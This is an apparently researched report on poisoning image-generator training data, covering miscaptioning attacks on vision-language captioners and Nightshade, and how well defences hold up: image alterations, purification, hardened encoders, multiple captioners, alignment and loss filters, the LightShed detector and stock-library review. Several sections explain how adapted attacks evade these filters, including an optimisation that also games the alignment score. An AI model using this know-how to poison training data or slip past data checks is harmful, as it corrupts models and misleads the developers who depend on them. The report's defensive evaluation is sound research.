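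People have the means to try. Shan and colleagues report 250,000 downloads of the Nightshade app in its first five days, although downloads don't show how many altered images people posted or how many of those a developer collected. Wu and colleagues have published the code for their white-box attacks. They also announced plans for Hemlock, a separate tool for artists that would make miscaptioning available to people who can't run the research code.

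## What protects the captioning step, and what does it cost?

Several defences that need little compute stop the basic miscaptioning attack almost completely, but the most thoroughly tested ones fail against an attacker who prepares for them. Purifying every image with a diffusion model stopped images built to survive these defences, but it is very slow and makes the captions of ordinary images worse.

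Wu and colleagues ran the main tests in the white-box case, with CogVLM as the captioner and Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the generator. They used the same four pairs of concepts as in the black-box tests, which are easy to attack and therefore hard to defend. They then repeated the most important tests with an adapted attack, in which the attacker knows the developer's defences and settings and takes them into account when computing the images.

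### Altering the image before captioning

A developer can try to disrupt the attacker's precise pixel changes by captioning an altered copy of each image. The developer then pairs the caption with the original image, so the training images lose no quality.

Wu and colleagues tried JPEG compression, which discards fine detail; Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels; and Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel at random.

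| Alteration | Miscaptioning rate, basic attack | Miscaptioning rate, adapted attack | Poisoning success rate, basic attack | Poisoning success rate, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Gaussian blur | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Gaussian noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

A clean generator fails about 9% of the time, so compression and blur made the basic attack harmless. Noise prevented about three-quarters of the false captions, but the attack still succeeded 58% of the time. If the attacker supplied the usual 125 images per concept, about 32 false captions would have remained, and 25 were enough for the same success rate in the earlier dose experiment. A defence therefore has to stop nearly every false caption to protect the generator.

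The adapted attack includes compression in the optimisation. Real JPEG compression rounds numbers off, which makes it hard to calculate how a small pixel change affects the result, so the researchers used a smooth approximation. With x_s as the statue photograph and x_c as the cat photograph, the attacker looks for the change δ that gives

min over δ of Dist( φ(JPEG(x_s + δ)), φ(x_c) ) − α · sim(x_s + δ, C_c), subject to |δ| < ε

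The first term makes the compressed statue resemble the cat in the captioner's features. The second term targets a filter that developers apply after captioning. C_c is the caption of the cat photograph, sim is the alignment score between an image and a caption, and α is the weight on that score.

The formula doesn't include blur or noise, but many of the adapted images survived those too. So a developer who secretly switches from compression to blur would reduce the damage but not prevent it.

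Without any adaptation, the black-box attack still had a miscaptioning rate of 83% with blur, 77% with compression and 70% with noise. The rate with blur is slightly higher than the attack achieved on any of the three public captioners without a defence, so the researchers may have tested only images that had already been miscaptioned. Even so, most of those images were still miscaptioned after each alteration. The images probably survive compression because an attacker who doesn't know the captioner has to make them more robust anyway.

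### Comparing several altered copies

Developers can also use such alterations to detect an attack. Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, describe a defence that works in three steps:

1. It makes ten copies of the image, using crops, masked pixels, blur and compression, and passes them through the captioner's image encoder. If their features stay close to those of the original, the captioner describes the original as usual.
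2. If they don't, the captioner describes the original and all ten copies. If the captions agree, the developer keeps the original one.
3. If the captions disagree, a language model merges them and keeps the details that most of them share.

The researchers tried this on several small captioners and measured how closely the captions matched human-written ones. The table includes two of their attacks, both with a budget of 16/255. Wu and colleagues based their own attack on feature matching.

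| Attack | LLaVA, no defence | LLaVA with VALD | Qwen3-VL-4B, no defence | Qwen3-VL-4B with VALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Feature matching | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| M-Attack | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

In every test, VALD flagged at least 91% of the altered images and 4–7% of the unaltered ones. The results also provide some of the missing evidence on Qwen3-VL, although developers caption with larger versions than the one tested. The attacks damaged Qwen3-VL's captions less than LLaVA's, but still substantially. The scores don't show how often a caption named the attacker's concept.

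Captioning an image took 1.8 seconds without the defence, 1.9 seconds if the image passed the first check and 22.9 seconds if it went through every step. With a 5% false-alarm rate and no attack, the average would be about 3 seconds. Captioning 100 million images would then take about 82,000 GPU hours instead of 50,000. A varied web crawl might take longer, because thresholds set on one collection of photographs produced more false alarms on another.

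Kadvil and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about VALD, but their results for M-Attack give some idea of what one could do. M-Attack uses random crops during optimisation, and in their tests cropping alone gave no protection against it, although blur alone still worked well. Mixing alterations therefore helps against an attacker who has prepared for only one.

However, an attacker could prepare for all four. The first check looks for features that change when the image is altered, so an attacker would try to produce features that stay the same. Images like those that survived compression, blur and noise in Wu and colleagues' tests might often pass it.

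### Purifying the image

DiffPure, a stronger method, adds enough random noise to an image to obscure the attacker's changes, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. When Wu and colleagues applied it to images from their adapted attack, the miscaptioning rate fell to 1.7%.

The process also removes genuine detail. The average alignment score between captions and the original images fell from 0.31 to 0.24. Developers often discard pairs that score below 0.2, which would remove more than a quarter of the training set. A generator fine-tuned on 12,500 unpoisoned images after purification made obvious mistakes. A prompt for two small birds on rocks by the sea produced a picture without birds, and a prompt for two people at a table produced three people.

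Purifying 50,000 images took more than 26 days on one consumer graphics card, or about 45 seconds per image. At that speed, 1,000 such cards would need 52 days to purify 100 million images. Newer hardware would be faster, and a purifier designed for captioning might preserve more detail than the one tested, which was built to protect image classifiers. The researchers also kept its default settings.

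The 1.7% rate was also measured against an attacker who had prepared for compression and the alignment filter but not for purification, so the test doesn't show how well DiffPure resists someone who expects it.

### Hardening the image encoder

The defences described so far leave the captioner unchanged. A developer can also use adversarial training, which retrains the captioner's image encoder to resist small changes to an image. During training, a program repeatedly alters images to mislead the encoder, and the encoder learns to handle them correctly.

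*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes two ways to train CLIP, whose encoders many vision-language models use, to resist altered images. TeCoA trains the encoder to match altered images with the text of their correct labels. FARE uses no text and trains the encoder to give an altered image nearly the same features as the original encoder gave the unaltered one.

Kadvil and colleagues tested LLaVA with a FARE encoder against the same feature-matching attack. When the attack could change pixels by up to 16/255, the encoder raised the output's similarity to human captions from 0.27 to 0.57, recovering about two-thirds of the similarity lost to the attack. At 8/255 it recovered about three-quarters. Both attacks were stronger than those used to train the encoder, which were limited to 4/255.

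This protection makes captions less accurate on unaltered images, where the similarity fell from 0.72 to 0.67. A developer would have to accept slightly worse captions for the whole collection to protect against a small number of altered images.

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) measured a similar trade-off in a white-box test with a budget of only 2/255. The attack lowered the score of LLaVA's captions from 0.86 to 0.75. With FARE, the captions scored 0.81 under attack and 0.84 without one. With TeCoA, they scored lower than with FARE in both cases, at 0.78 and 0.81.

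A hardened encoder doesn't need to be kept secret. An attacker who downloads it and optimises images against it directly should still have to make larger changes to each image. Neither study reports a miscaptioning rate for a hardened captioner at 16/255.

### Asking the captioner more questions

Xu, Luo and Liu's own defence, PDA (paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation), changes the text given to the VLM but not the image. A language model rewords the instruction, splits it into simple questions about objects, colours or positions, and combines the VLM's answers into a caption. The idea is that an attack designed for one wording may fail on others.

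PDA protected question answering much better than captioning. When LLaVA was under attack, PDA raised its accuracy on a question-answering test from 45% to 75%, but raised its caption score only from 0.753 to 0.774. The attack had lowered the caption score by 0.105, so PDA recovered about a fifth of the loss.

It would probably be even less effective against the attack by Wu and colleagues, which worked almost equally well with every captioning instruction they tried. If the altered features represent a cat, the captioning model should also answer "cat" when asked about the main object.

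The researchers tested PDA against an attacker who knew about it and optimised each image over many possible rewordings. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 70% on question answering in the worst case and from 57% to 53% on image classification. They didn't run this attack on captions. In the classification test, each image took 15.5 seconds with the full method and 4.5 seconds without it.

### Using several captioners

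An image that causes one captioner to write a false caption may fail on another, so a developer can have several VLMs caption each image and choose among the results. Nvidia did this for its SANA generator, picking captions at random but favouring those with higher CLIP alignment scores, with a setting to adjust the strength of that preference.

Wu and colleagues copied this method with LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, and attacked it with their adapted images.

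| How the developer chooses a caption | Miscaptioning rate | Poisoning success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always the one with the highest alignment score | 99% | 84% |
| Most random setting | 38% | 60% |

Choosing the best-scoring caption helped the attacker. The adapted attack raises the score that CLIP gives to the false caption, so that caption can be chosen even if the other two captioners correctly describe a statue. With the most random setting, each of the three captions has a roughly equal chance of being chosen. The 38% figure is close to one in three, so the images probably fooled only one captioner in most cases.

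Random choice still left enough false captions to do serious damage. A developer might do better by discarding images on which the captioners disagree about the main subject, though Wu and colleagues didn't test this. In the black-box tests, CogVLM wrote the false caption for only 19% of the altered images, so no more than 19% could have fooled all three captioners. But an attacker who knew which public captioners the developer used could optimise against all of them at once. The developer would also have to caption every image three times and would lose some unaltered images that are hard to caption.

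### Filtering the finished pairs

Once an image has a caption, a developer can check whether the pair looks suspicious. Wu and colleagues compared several filters, each configured to discard 5% of clean pairs.

Most filters missed the poison. An aesthetic filter caught 6% of it, about as much as discarding 5% of the pairs at random would have. A filter that compared captions with a set of well-written ones caught only 1%, because the false captions were fluent and detailed.

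A filter based on the generator's training loss caught 45% of poisoned images. It removes image-caption pairs that give an existing generator a high loss, as miscaptioned images tend to. But it would leave about 69 of 125 poisoned images, and in the dose experiment 50 were enough for an 82% success rate. It also tends to discard clean images that differ from the generator's training data, which may be the ones a developer most wants to add.

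The alignment filter caught every poisoned pair from the basic attack. The attacker had changed the statue's features only in CogVLM's encoder. CLIP's own encoder still produced the features of a statue, so a caption about a cat scored poorly.

The same filter caught 6% of the poisoned pairs in the adapted attack. The attacker had included the alignment score in the optimisation, so CLIP scored the statue and the cat caption about the same as a genuine pair.

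A filter is an independent check only if its model makes different mistakes from the captioner. CLIP and most captioners turn images into features in similar ways, and some captioners, such as LLaVA, use a CLIP encoder. If altering an image of a statue gives it the features of a cat in both models, the captioner writes "cat" and the filter accepts the caption.

The attacker may not even need to target the filter to get past it. The alignment filter caught only 13% of the images from the black-box attack, whose formula contains no alignment score. The filter probably used one of the CLIP encoders that the attack targets, or a similar one.

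### Having another model check the caption

A VLM can check a caption in more detail than a single alignment score can. For LLaDA-Image, Chen and colleagues use a VLM to check each caption and grade it as faithful, slightly wrong or hallucinated. A small error in colour, number or position counts as slightly wrong, while an object that clearly isn't in the image counts as a hallucination. A photograph of a statue captioned as a cat should therefore fail the check.

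But the checking model has to recognise the statue. When it checks its own caption, an alteration that misled it the first time will probably mislead it again. The pipeline's other captioner belongs to the same Qwen family, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the checker. Chen and colleagues designed the check to catch ordinary errors and didn't test it on altered images. A checker from a different family should give more protection, although the black-box attacks show that one image can fool several unrelated VLMs.

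Another method, *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024), checks a caption by giving it to a text-to-image model and using image encoders to compare the generated image with the original. If the captioner has described a statue as a cat, the generated image will show a cat and should differ clearly from the original. In tests on three captioning models, the method detected attacks with 86–94% accuracy when the attacker had no access to the captioner, and 89–99% when the attacker refined the images by querying it.

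The comparison has the same weakness as an alignment filter, because the encoder used for it might also give an altered picture of a statue the features of a cat. Fares and colleagues therefore choose the generator and encoders at random for each check and add a little noise to the encoders' weights. They designed an attack for someone who knows the captioner, the detection method and every model that might be chosen, and report that the defence remains useful against it. The main drawback is that the developer has to generate a picture for every caption.

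*RICO* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) improves captions by turning them back into images. FLUX draws an image from the caption, and GPT-4o compares it with the original and corrects the text. After two rounds, accuracy on a caption benchmark rose from 42% to 59%. This process might also correct the false caption of an altered image if the alteration doesn't fool GPT-4o, but the researchers built it for accuracy, not security. Because the process is expensive, they also trained a faster captioner to write similar captions directly. That captioner skips the comparison, so it would lose any protection the comparison gave.

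### What the attacker has to know

The defences differ in how much information an attacker needs to get past them, and in whether anyone has tried.

| Defence | Tested against an adapted attack on captions? | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, blur or noise | Yes, with images adapted to JPEG | The captioner's encoder and roughly how the developer alters images |
| Comparing altered copies (VALD) | No, except for an attack that anticipates cropping | The captioner's encoder and the types of alteration |
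| Purification (DiffPure) | No, only with images adapted to other defences | The captioner's encoder and the purifier |
| Hardened encoder | Yes, at a small budget | The hardened encoder |
| Rewording the question (PDA) | No, only on other tasks | The captioner and how the developer rewords questions |
| Several captioners | Yes, through the score used to choose a caption | One captioner's encoder and the scoring model |
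| Alignment filter | Yes | The scoring model or a similar one |
| Loss and caption-quality filters | No | The generator or the model caption set |
| Second VLM | No | Both VLMs or similar ones |
| Redrawing the caption (MirrorCheck) | Yes | The captioner and all the generators and encoders that might be used |

Keeping these details secret helps, but the black-box results suggest that it isn't enough. Images optimised against many public encoders got past both the alterations and the alignment filter, even though the attacker had no information about the developer's pipeline.

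Companies that sell captioning could also watch for attackers testing images on their service. But existing detection methods rely on spotting thousands of similar queries, and Wu and colleagues needed only five per image. An attacker could also spread those queries over several accounts.

Developers have an advantage in timing. An attacker usually can't change the copies of an image that others have downloaded, but a developer can wait, caption the image with a newer model, and choose defences that didn't exist when the attacker made it. An image that fools current captioners may not fool later ones, so an attacker who wants lasting results would have to keep posting new images.

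## What do aesthetic and quality filters remove?

Aesthetic and quality filters can remove most of the images a developer collects, but they remove poisoned and clean images at similar rates, so the ratio between the two stays roughly the same. Detectors built specifically to recognise Nightshade work far better, and one can also undo Nightshade's changes to an image.

### How an aesthetic filter works

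An aesthetic filter scores how attractive an image looks. To build one, a developer collects judgments from people, who either rate images on a scale or choose the better of two. An image encoder such as CLIP turns each image into features, and a small model learns to predict the judgments from those features. The developer then uses the model to score images nobody has rated and discards those below a chosen threshold.

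For *WeLM-Image*, Tencent based its scores on choices between pairs of images. The method resembles the Elo system in chess, which works out players' ratings from who beat whom. In the usual version, the chance that a judge prefers image A to image B depends on the difference between their scores, s_A and s_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If judges choose A over B 73% of the time, A's score should be about one point higher. Tencent collected these choices from people or other models, then trained a scoring model on the resulting rankings.

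A developer can also use a zero-shot score, which needs no ratings because it relies on what CLIP has already learned. For example, the filter can check whether an image's features are closer to those of the phrase "good photo" or "bad photo".

Other filters check different properties, few of which are closely related to poison. The last column below is a judgment based on how each filter works, except for the alignment filter, which researchers have tested.

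| Filter | What it checks | Likely effect on poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Width and height in pixels | Removes small ones, as it does with clean images |
| Blur | Sharpness of edges and detail | Little, because the alterations don't blur the picture |
| Noise | Grain or speckle | May remove the most heavily altered |
| Duplicates | Near-identical copies | Stops an attacker from posting one image many times |
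| Watermarks and text | Logos and lettering | Removes or labels marked images, whether poisoned or clean |
| Alignment | Fit between image and caption | Removes most mismatched-caption poisons and about half of Nightshade images |

### How much developers discard

Tencent's WeChat team started WeLM-Image with about 5 billion images from the internet, its own collections, and public and licensed datasets. It removed small, blurry, duplicated and unsafe images, among others, and kept about 0.6 billion, or 12%. Nearly 60% of these were in the resolution groups of 1,024 pixels or more. Another Tencent team kept less than half of a pool of more than 10 billion images for HunyuanImage 3.0.

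Most of the images kept for WeLM-Image had middling aesthetic scores, so the team evidently didn't limit the pool to the most attractive pictures. The team stores each image's score and can use it later to build training mixtures of different quality. This lets a developer train on a broad selection first and save the highest-scoring images for the final stages.

If poisoned images pass at the average rate of 12%, an attacker who needs 100 in the training set must get a developer to collect about 830. An artist with 20 images in the raw collection could expect two or three to remain. If each image passed or failed independently, the chance that none remained would be 8%. But one artist's images tend to be similar in size and style, so a filter is more likely to keep many of them or almost none.

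Because resolution filters remove small images, an artist who posts only small previews may keep more work out of a high-resolution training set than one who posts full-size images altered with Nightshade. But a developer who sets a low minimum size, or enlarges small images, would still use the previews.

### Can an aesthetic filter spot an altered image?

Wu and colleagues tested a quality filter based on zero-shot CLIP scores on altered images with wrong captions. It removed 6% of them, barely more than the 5% of clean images it discarded. About 117 of the 125 altered images for each concept remained, more than enough to poison the generator.

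The filter still failed to separate altered images from clean ones when Wu and colleagues doubled their usual limit on pixel changes to 32/255. An aesthetic score mostly reflects things like subject, composition and lighting, which the attacker doesn't change.

However, the test covered only four pairs of concepts and used a collection of high-quality photographs, so the clean images had few obvious flaws. The filter also wasn't trained on human ratings, and one trained on ratings from people who disliked visible artefacts might do better.

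A developer who discards 88% of a collection applies a much stricter standard than this test did. The stricter standard would remove many more altered images, but if their scores are distributed like those of clean images, it would remove clean images at the same rate.

Nightshade may lower the scores of some kinds of art. MediaNama (2024), a technology news site, reported that Nightshade's developers warn its changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. Nightshade could therefore lower the score of a cartoon with large areas of plain colour more than that of a heavily textured oil painting. Wu and colleagues used photographs, so we can't tell from their results how large this effect is.

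### Does finished artwork pass more often?

Finished artwork probably passes these filters more often than the average web image, since a raw collection also includes icons, thumbnails, screenshots and blurred snapshots. Professional illustrators often post large, sharp pictures, which should easily pass the basic checks. An aesthetic model trained on people's preferences should also score many of these pictures higher than casual photographs.

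LAION selected the pictures in LAION-Aesthetic with a model that scores images for aesthetic quality. Many of them show a single object against an empty background, more like a product photograph than a painting, so a high score doesn't mean that an image is art.

Some kinds of art also seem to be much better represented in that dataset than others. Counting each word together with words close to it in meaning, Shan and colleagues found that "portrait" accounted for 3.28% of the data, "sculpture" for 0.98%, and "anime" for only 0.036%. These figures don't show what the filter preferred, because there are no matching counts for the images it rejected. Anime may have been rare in the English-language captions before filtering, and "portrait" covers photographs as well as paintings.

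Aesthetic scoring matters most to artists whose work differs from what the scorer's judges liked. Rough sketches, deliberately ugly drawings and unfamiliar styles may all score poorly. A low score helps artists who want to stay out of training sets, but it hinders those trying to poison a model, because many of their altered images will never be used.

### Does a smaller pool make each poison count for more?

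Filtering also removes clean images, so each poisoned image that remains makes up a larger share of the training data. Whether this helps the attacker depends on how often poisoned images pass the filter compared with clean ones.

Suppose a raw collection contains c clean images of dogs and p poisoned ones. If a share k_c of the clean images and a share k_p of the poisoned ones pass the filters, the ratio of poisoned to clean images becomes

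(k_p · p) / (k_c · c)

If clean and poisoned images pass the filter at the same rate, the ratio of poisoned to clean images doesn't change. The table uses 100,000 clean images, 2,000 poisoned ones and a 12% pass rate for clean images. The starting ratio is 2%, the average Shan and colleagues found Nightshade needed when they trained models from scratch.

| Pass rate for poisoned images | Clean images left | Poisoned images left | Ratio of poisoned to clean |
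|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12,000 | 120 | 1% |
| 12% | 12,000 | 240 | 2% |
| 24% | 12,000 | 480 | 4% |

In the middle row, an attack that was just strong enough before filtering is still just strong enough afterwards. This fits Shan and colleagues' finding that the number of Nightshade images needed grows in proportion to the number of clean images for a concept. Poisoning a model trained on an eighth of the clean images should therefore take about an eighth as many poison images. If only the absolute number of poison samples mattered, as seems to be the case in language models, filtering would weaken the attack in all three rows.

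The bottom row is plausible if the attackers are skilled artists. Their paintings of dogs may pass the filter twice as often as ordinary snapshots of dogs, which would double the ratio. Such images are also more likely to reach the small, high-quality sets that developers use in the final stages of training, where each poisoned image has more influence.

Developers also change the balance between concepts after filtering. For WeLM-Image, Tencent set a quota for each concept, searched for images that matched the concept, and then checked that matching from image to concept gave the same result. This gives rare subjects more weight than they have on the web. It also makes a poisoned image of a rare subject more likely to be selected, because fewer other images are available to fill the quota. The matching step would probably accept a Nightshade picture of a dog, because most image encoders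 still encode it as a dog.

### Filters that look for bad pairs

An alignment filter compares the image with its caption, so it can catch errors that an aesthetic filter can't. Shan and colleagues tested one that caught 89% of mismatched-caption poisons but was much less effective against Nightshade. They also measured how well this filter and one based on training loss each protected a generator from Nightshade.

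| Method | Nightshade images caught | Clean data discarded | Drop in attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment filter | 47% | 10% | under 4% |
| High-loss filter | 47% | 10% | under 5% |
| Outlier detection on training gradients | under 32% | 10% | not given |

The attack barely weakened because the researchers had supplied 300 poisoned images per concept. On average, 159 remained after filtering, and about 100 were usually enough for the attack to succeed. An attacker who started with only 100 images would have been left with 53, close to the number that succeeded 70–80% of the time. The filter therefore gives some protection against a small attack but little against a large one.

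A 10% loss of clean data also becomes a problem when poison is rare. If a million pairs include 1,000 Nightshade images, the alignment filter would flag about 470 of them along with 99,900 clean pairs. Nobody could review that many by hand, so the developer would have to discard them all or keep them all. Many developers already discard poorly aligned pairs for other reasons, so they get the extra protection without losing any more data.

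Shan and colleagues suggest that a developer might catch more of the poison by building an alignment model whose features are more like the generator's, but they didn't test this. For miscaptioned images, an attacker can also include the alignment score in the optimisation, as Wu and colleagues did.

A developer could also look for a sudden rise in the number of images of one concept. To measure how much these numbers vary without an attack, Shan and colleagues drew pairs of random samples from LAION-5B, each with 500,000 image-caption pairs. More than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two samples. Adding 300 poison samples to the training data of the model they trained from scratch changed the frequency by less than 30% for over 91% of the targeted concepts. Investigating every increase large enough to suggest poisoning would therefore lead to many false alarms,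 and concept frequencies in a real web collection also change with the news and the season.

### Detectors built for Nightshade

General filters look for ugly images or bad captions, whereas *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built to find the alterations that protection tools make to images. Because these tools are public, anyone can create training examples by running their own images through them, and will know exactly what changed.

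LightShed then works in three steps, which *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* sets out in more detail:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and builds an output from the compressed version, learns to ignore the picture's content and reproduce only the alteration. Its output is an estimate, δ̂, of what the protection tool added.
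2. The program measures the entropy of that estimate, H(δ̂) = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the share of values in it that fall into group i. A nearly blank estimate has low entropy and a detailed pattern has high entropy. If the entropy is above a threshold, the program flags the image.
3. For a flagged image x, the program subtracts the estimate to get a cleaned version, x_clean = x − δ̂.

In Foerster and colleagues' tests, LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. If the same rate held on the web, an attacker would have to get 500,000 poisoned images collected for 100 to go undetected. LightShed would then be a far stronger defence than any of the general filters.

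However, that rate applies to a known tool. LightShed was trained on the output of existing protection schemes, and someone who changed the algorithm could produce alterations that weren't in its training data. Foerster and colleagues report that a single model can recognise several types of alteration, so a small change may not be enough to avoid detection. A web collection also contains images that people have cropped, filtered, compressed or generated with AI, and the detector might wrongly flag some of these. If it flagged one clean image in 10,000, it would flag 60,000 in a collection of 600 million, but losing them would make little difference to a developer.

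Nightshade is easy to detect partly because its alterations have a regular structure. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations*, existing protection tools use only a limited range of the possible changes to an image, so a network can learn to recognise them. Less regular alterations that adapt to each part of the picture might be harder to find, but they would still have to mislead the generator, which may itself leave a recognisable pattern.

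### Discarding an image or repairing it

Shan and colleagues anticipated good detectors for Nightshade but argued that the tool would still be useful, because a developer who discards every altered image has in effect honoured a request not to train on it. That would satisfy an artist who only wants to be left out.

LightShed's third step undermines this argument. If a developer can remove the alteration and train on the cleaned picture, the artist neither keeps the picture out of training nor damages the model. Foerster warned in the University of Cambridge's announcement that artists who use Nightshade still risk having their work used for training without their consent. The researchers presented LightShed as a call for better protection rather than an attack on the tools.

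Discarding flagged images is simpler than repairing them and avoids the risk that a repaired image still contains some of the poison. For a common subject, there are plenty of other pictures. Repair makes more sense for a rare style or a well-known artist whose work is hard to replace, but it could create legal problems for a company that knowingly removes a protection the artist added.

It isn't clear whether any developer uses such a detector. The quality filters described in *WeLM-Image* check for ordinary defects and unsafe content, not deliberate alterations. The LightShed project shares its code only on request and for research, but a company with its own engineers could build a similar detector from the published method. Glaze and Nightshade together had nearly nine million downloads by mid-2025, which gives a large developer some reason to try.

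When Nightshade's developers released the tool in January 2024, they cautioned that it was unlikely to stay effective over long periods because AI companies would find ways around it, according to MediaNama. They also said that the poison survives cropping, compression, added noise and screenshots. LightShed doesn't contradict that claim, because it estimates the alteration and subtracts it rather than applying a general edit to the image.

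The newest version on the University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) page is a bug fix from April 2024, more than a year before Foerster and colleagues presented their detector, LightShed. Artists who use that version are therefore probably making the kind of image LightShed was trained to recognise.

The same approach might work against miscaptioning attacks. Foerster and colleagues' results don't show whether it would, because their best-known test cases, Nightshade and Glaze, target image generators rather than captioners. But a developer could generate enough examples to train a detector using Wu and colleagues' public attack code, or using Hemlock, their planned tool for artists, if they release it. An attacker who keeps the method private would be harder to detect, but secrecy isn't possible for a tool meant for thousands of artists.

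## Do licensed image collections keep poisoned images out?

Licensed collections leave out most pictures that people post on their own websites, so an attacker has to get poisoned images in another way. The most obvious is to upload them to a stock library, which sells licences to photographs and illustrations from many contributors. Stock libraries review uploads, but the criteria that Adobe and Shutterstock publish don't mention hidden pixel changes. No published study appears to have tested stock reviewers with poisoned images.

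### Which models train only on licensed or cleared images?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The table draws on the *Public Summary of Training Content* from Adobe (2025) and from Bria (2026), a summary from Getty Images, and *F Lite*, Freepik's announcement of a smaller open model.

| Image generator | Training images | Sources |
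|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly Image Model 5 | More than 1 billion | Licensed images, openly licensed and public-domain images, private datasets from third parties, Adobe's own synthetic images |
| Bria FIBO | 479 million | Licensing deals with image suppliers |
| Generative AI by Getty Images | 479 million | Getty Images and Bria's other suppliers; the model builds on a version of FIBO |
| Freepik F Lite | 80 million | Freepik's stock library |

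Adobe's sources are broader than its marketing suggests. Adobe says on its website that it trains Firefly on licensed content, such as Adobe Stock, and on public-domain works whose copyright has expired. The EU summary also lists Open Images v7, a large public dataset of permissively licensed images, and private datasets from unnamed third parties. Between March 2023 and May 2024, Adobe also searched Flickr and other sites for public-domain images, including recent ones whose owners had given up their rights. It did this in "limited amounts" and without a crawler.

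Anyone with a Flickr account can upload a photograph and give up the rights to it. Adobe Stock doesn't accept public-domain content, so the Flickr images probably never passed its moderators. The other checks Adobe describes for its training data are for illegal and harmful content. The search continued for about four months after Nightshade was released. A poisoned image could have entered Firefly's training data this way, although nothing suggests that one did.

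Bria's rules are stricter. It uses no public datasets, crawled images or synthetic images, and its suppliers must guarantee that their pictures are original and made by people. Those suppliers include Getty Images and the marketplaces Alamy and Envato, according to Digiday, a trade publication. But Bria's guarantees cover only the parts of its FIBO model that it trained itself. The image encoder comes from Alibaba and the text encoder from Hugging Face, and Bria makes no claim about the data used to train either.

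Anyone can download the borrowed image encoder that FIBO uses, so an attacker could compute Nightshade-style feature-space poison against that exact encoder. The difficult part would be getting the poisoned images into a supplier's collection. If they got in, they could affect Getty's generator as well as Bria's. Bria also uses other companies' AI models to write its captions, so a miscaptioning attack could work on a licensed image as it could on a scraped one.

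Shutterstock sells training data to other developers, including OpenAI and the Korean company LG. Shutterstock says that it trains its own AI models only on properly licensed content and that it requires its partners to do the same. Its image generator runs on partners' technology, which Shutterstock describes as trained "using datasets licensed from Shutterstock", but the partners may also have used other data.

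Creative Commons collections offer less control than stock libraries because owners can license their own pictures without anyone having to inspect them first. The Creative Commons collection Common-Catalog-CC-BY supplied 11.0 million images to the MONET dataset by Aubin and colleagues. Its images come from YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr photographs compiled years before Nightshade existed, so their age protects them from Nightshade better than their licence does.

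### What changes for an attacker?

Selling a picture through a stock library requires proof of identity, unlike posting one on a website. Under Adobe's *Account and submission guidelines*, contributors must be adults, provide tax and payment details, and use a name that matches their legal documents. Adobe also requires new contributors to verify a mobile phone number, and since March 2025 it has required written approval for additional accounts.

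These rules make it harder to spread thousands of altered images over many accounts, especially as Adobe also limits uploads, but they won't stop a determined contributor with one account.

Records also help after an attack. Shutterstock keeps a database of every item used in its training datasets so that it can pay contributors, and Bria's catalogue links each image to its origin. If a developer finds one poisoned image, the supplier can identify the contributor and check everything else from the same account. With scraped data, the developer may have only a web address.

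Removing poisoned images from the next dataset may not repair a model that has already trained on them, since Nightshade's effect can survive further training on clean images.

Contributors who change their minds about AI training have limited options. Shutterstock's opt-out applies only to future datasets, and about 1% of contributors had used it when Shutterstock last gave a figure. Adobe offers no opt-out from training for Adobe Stock content. A contributor who objects to the training has a motive to upload altered pictures and may already have a trusted account, but would risk losing that account and its income.

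A stock library also gives an attacker information that a website doesn't. Adobe tells contributors whether it has accepted each upload and gives a reason for each refusal, so an attacker could alter images to different degrees and see which ones pass. Adobe also pays a yearly bonus to contributors whose content it considered for Firefly training. An attacker who received the bonus would learn that Adobe had considered at least some of their images, but not which ones or whether the final model was trained on them.

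Bria doesn't crawl the web, so if an artist posts only to a personal site, Nightshade images there can't affect FIBO, and the artist doesn't need them to keep the work out of FIBO's training set. The exception is when someone else uploads the work to a stock library. Adobe forbids this, but to enforce the rule its moderators would have to recognise the picture or receive a complaint.

### What do reviewers check?

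Adobe's moderators assess technical quality, intellectual property, commercial value, originality, and whether titles and keywords describe the picture accurately. Shutterstock's *How is content reviewed?* lists similar criteria and adds that reviewers may differ in what they accept. Shutterstock combines human reviewers with automated checks.

Review should stop crude poison, where the caption plainly doesn't match the image. A reviewer who opens a photograph of a cat titled "dog running in snow" has an obvious reason to reject it, and a contributor who uploads hundreds of them would attract attention. Subtler errors are more likely to pass. A reviewer may not be able to tell one small grey bird from another, so a false species name could enter the collection.

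The false name then affects a model only if a developer trains on it. Shutterstock's datasets can include the contributor's description, keywords and categories, and labels from Shutterstock's machine-learning models. A customer who uses the contributor's text as a caption is exposed to false labels much like one who uses alt text, although someone has at least reviewed the contributor's text. Bria uses AI-written captions instead, which would remove most such labels.

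Artists' names are harder to poison in Adobe Stock than on the web. To protect artists' rights, Adobe bans the names of artists, real people and fictional characters from titles and keywords, as well as phrases such as "in the style of". The ban also makes it hard for an attacker to attach a painter's name to ordinary fantasy paintings, and that attack is one of the most likely to survive recaptioning.

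Nightshade is harder to stop because its images have accurate titles. A reviewer might still notice the changes to an image, especially on flat colours. Adobe's moderators look for noise and artefacts, and its *Common reasons for content refusal* lists heavy editing and over-sharpening. These checks could catch a strongly altered cartoon, but a weaker alteration in a textured photograph may look like ordinary grain.

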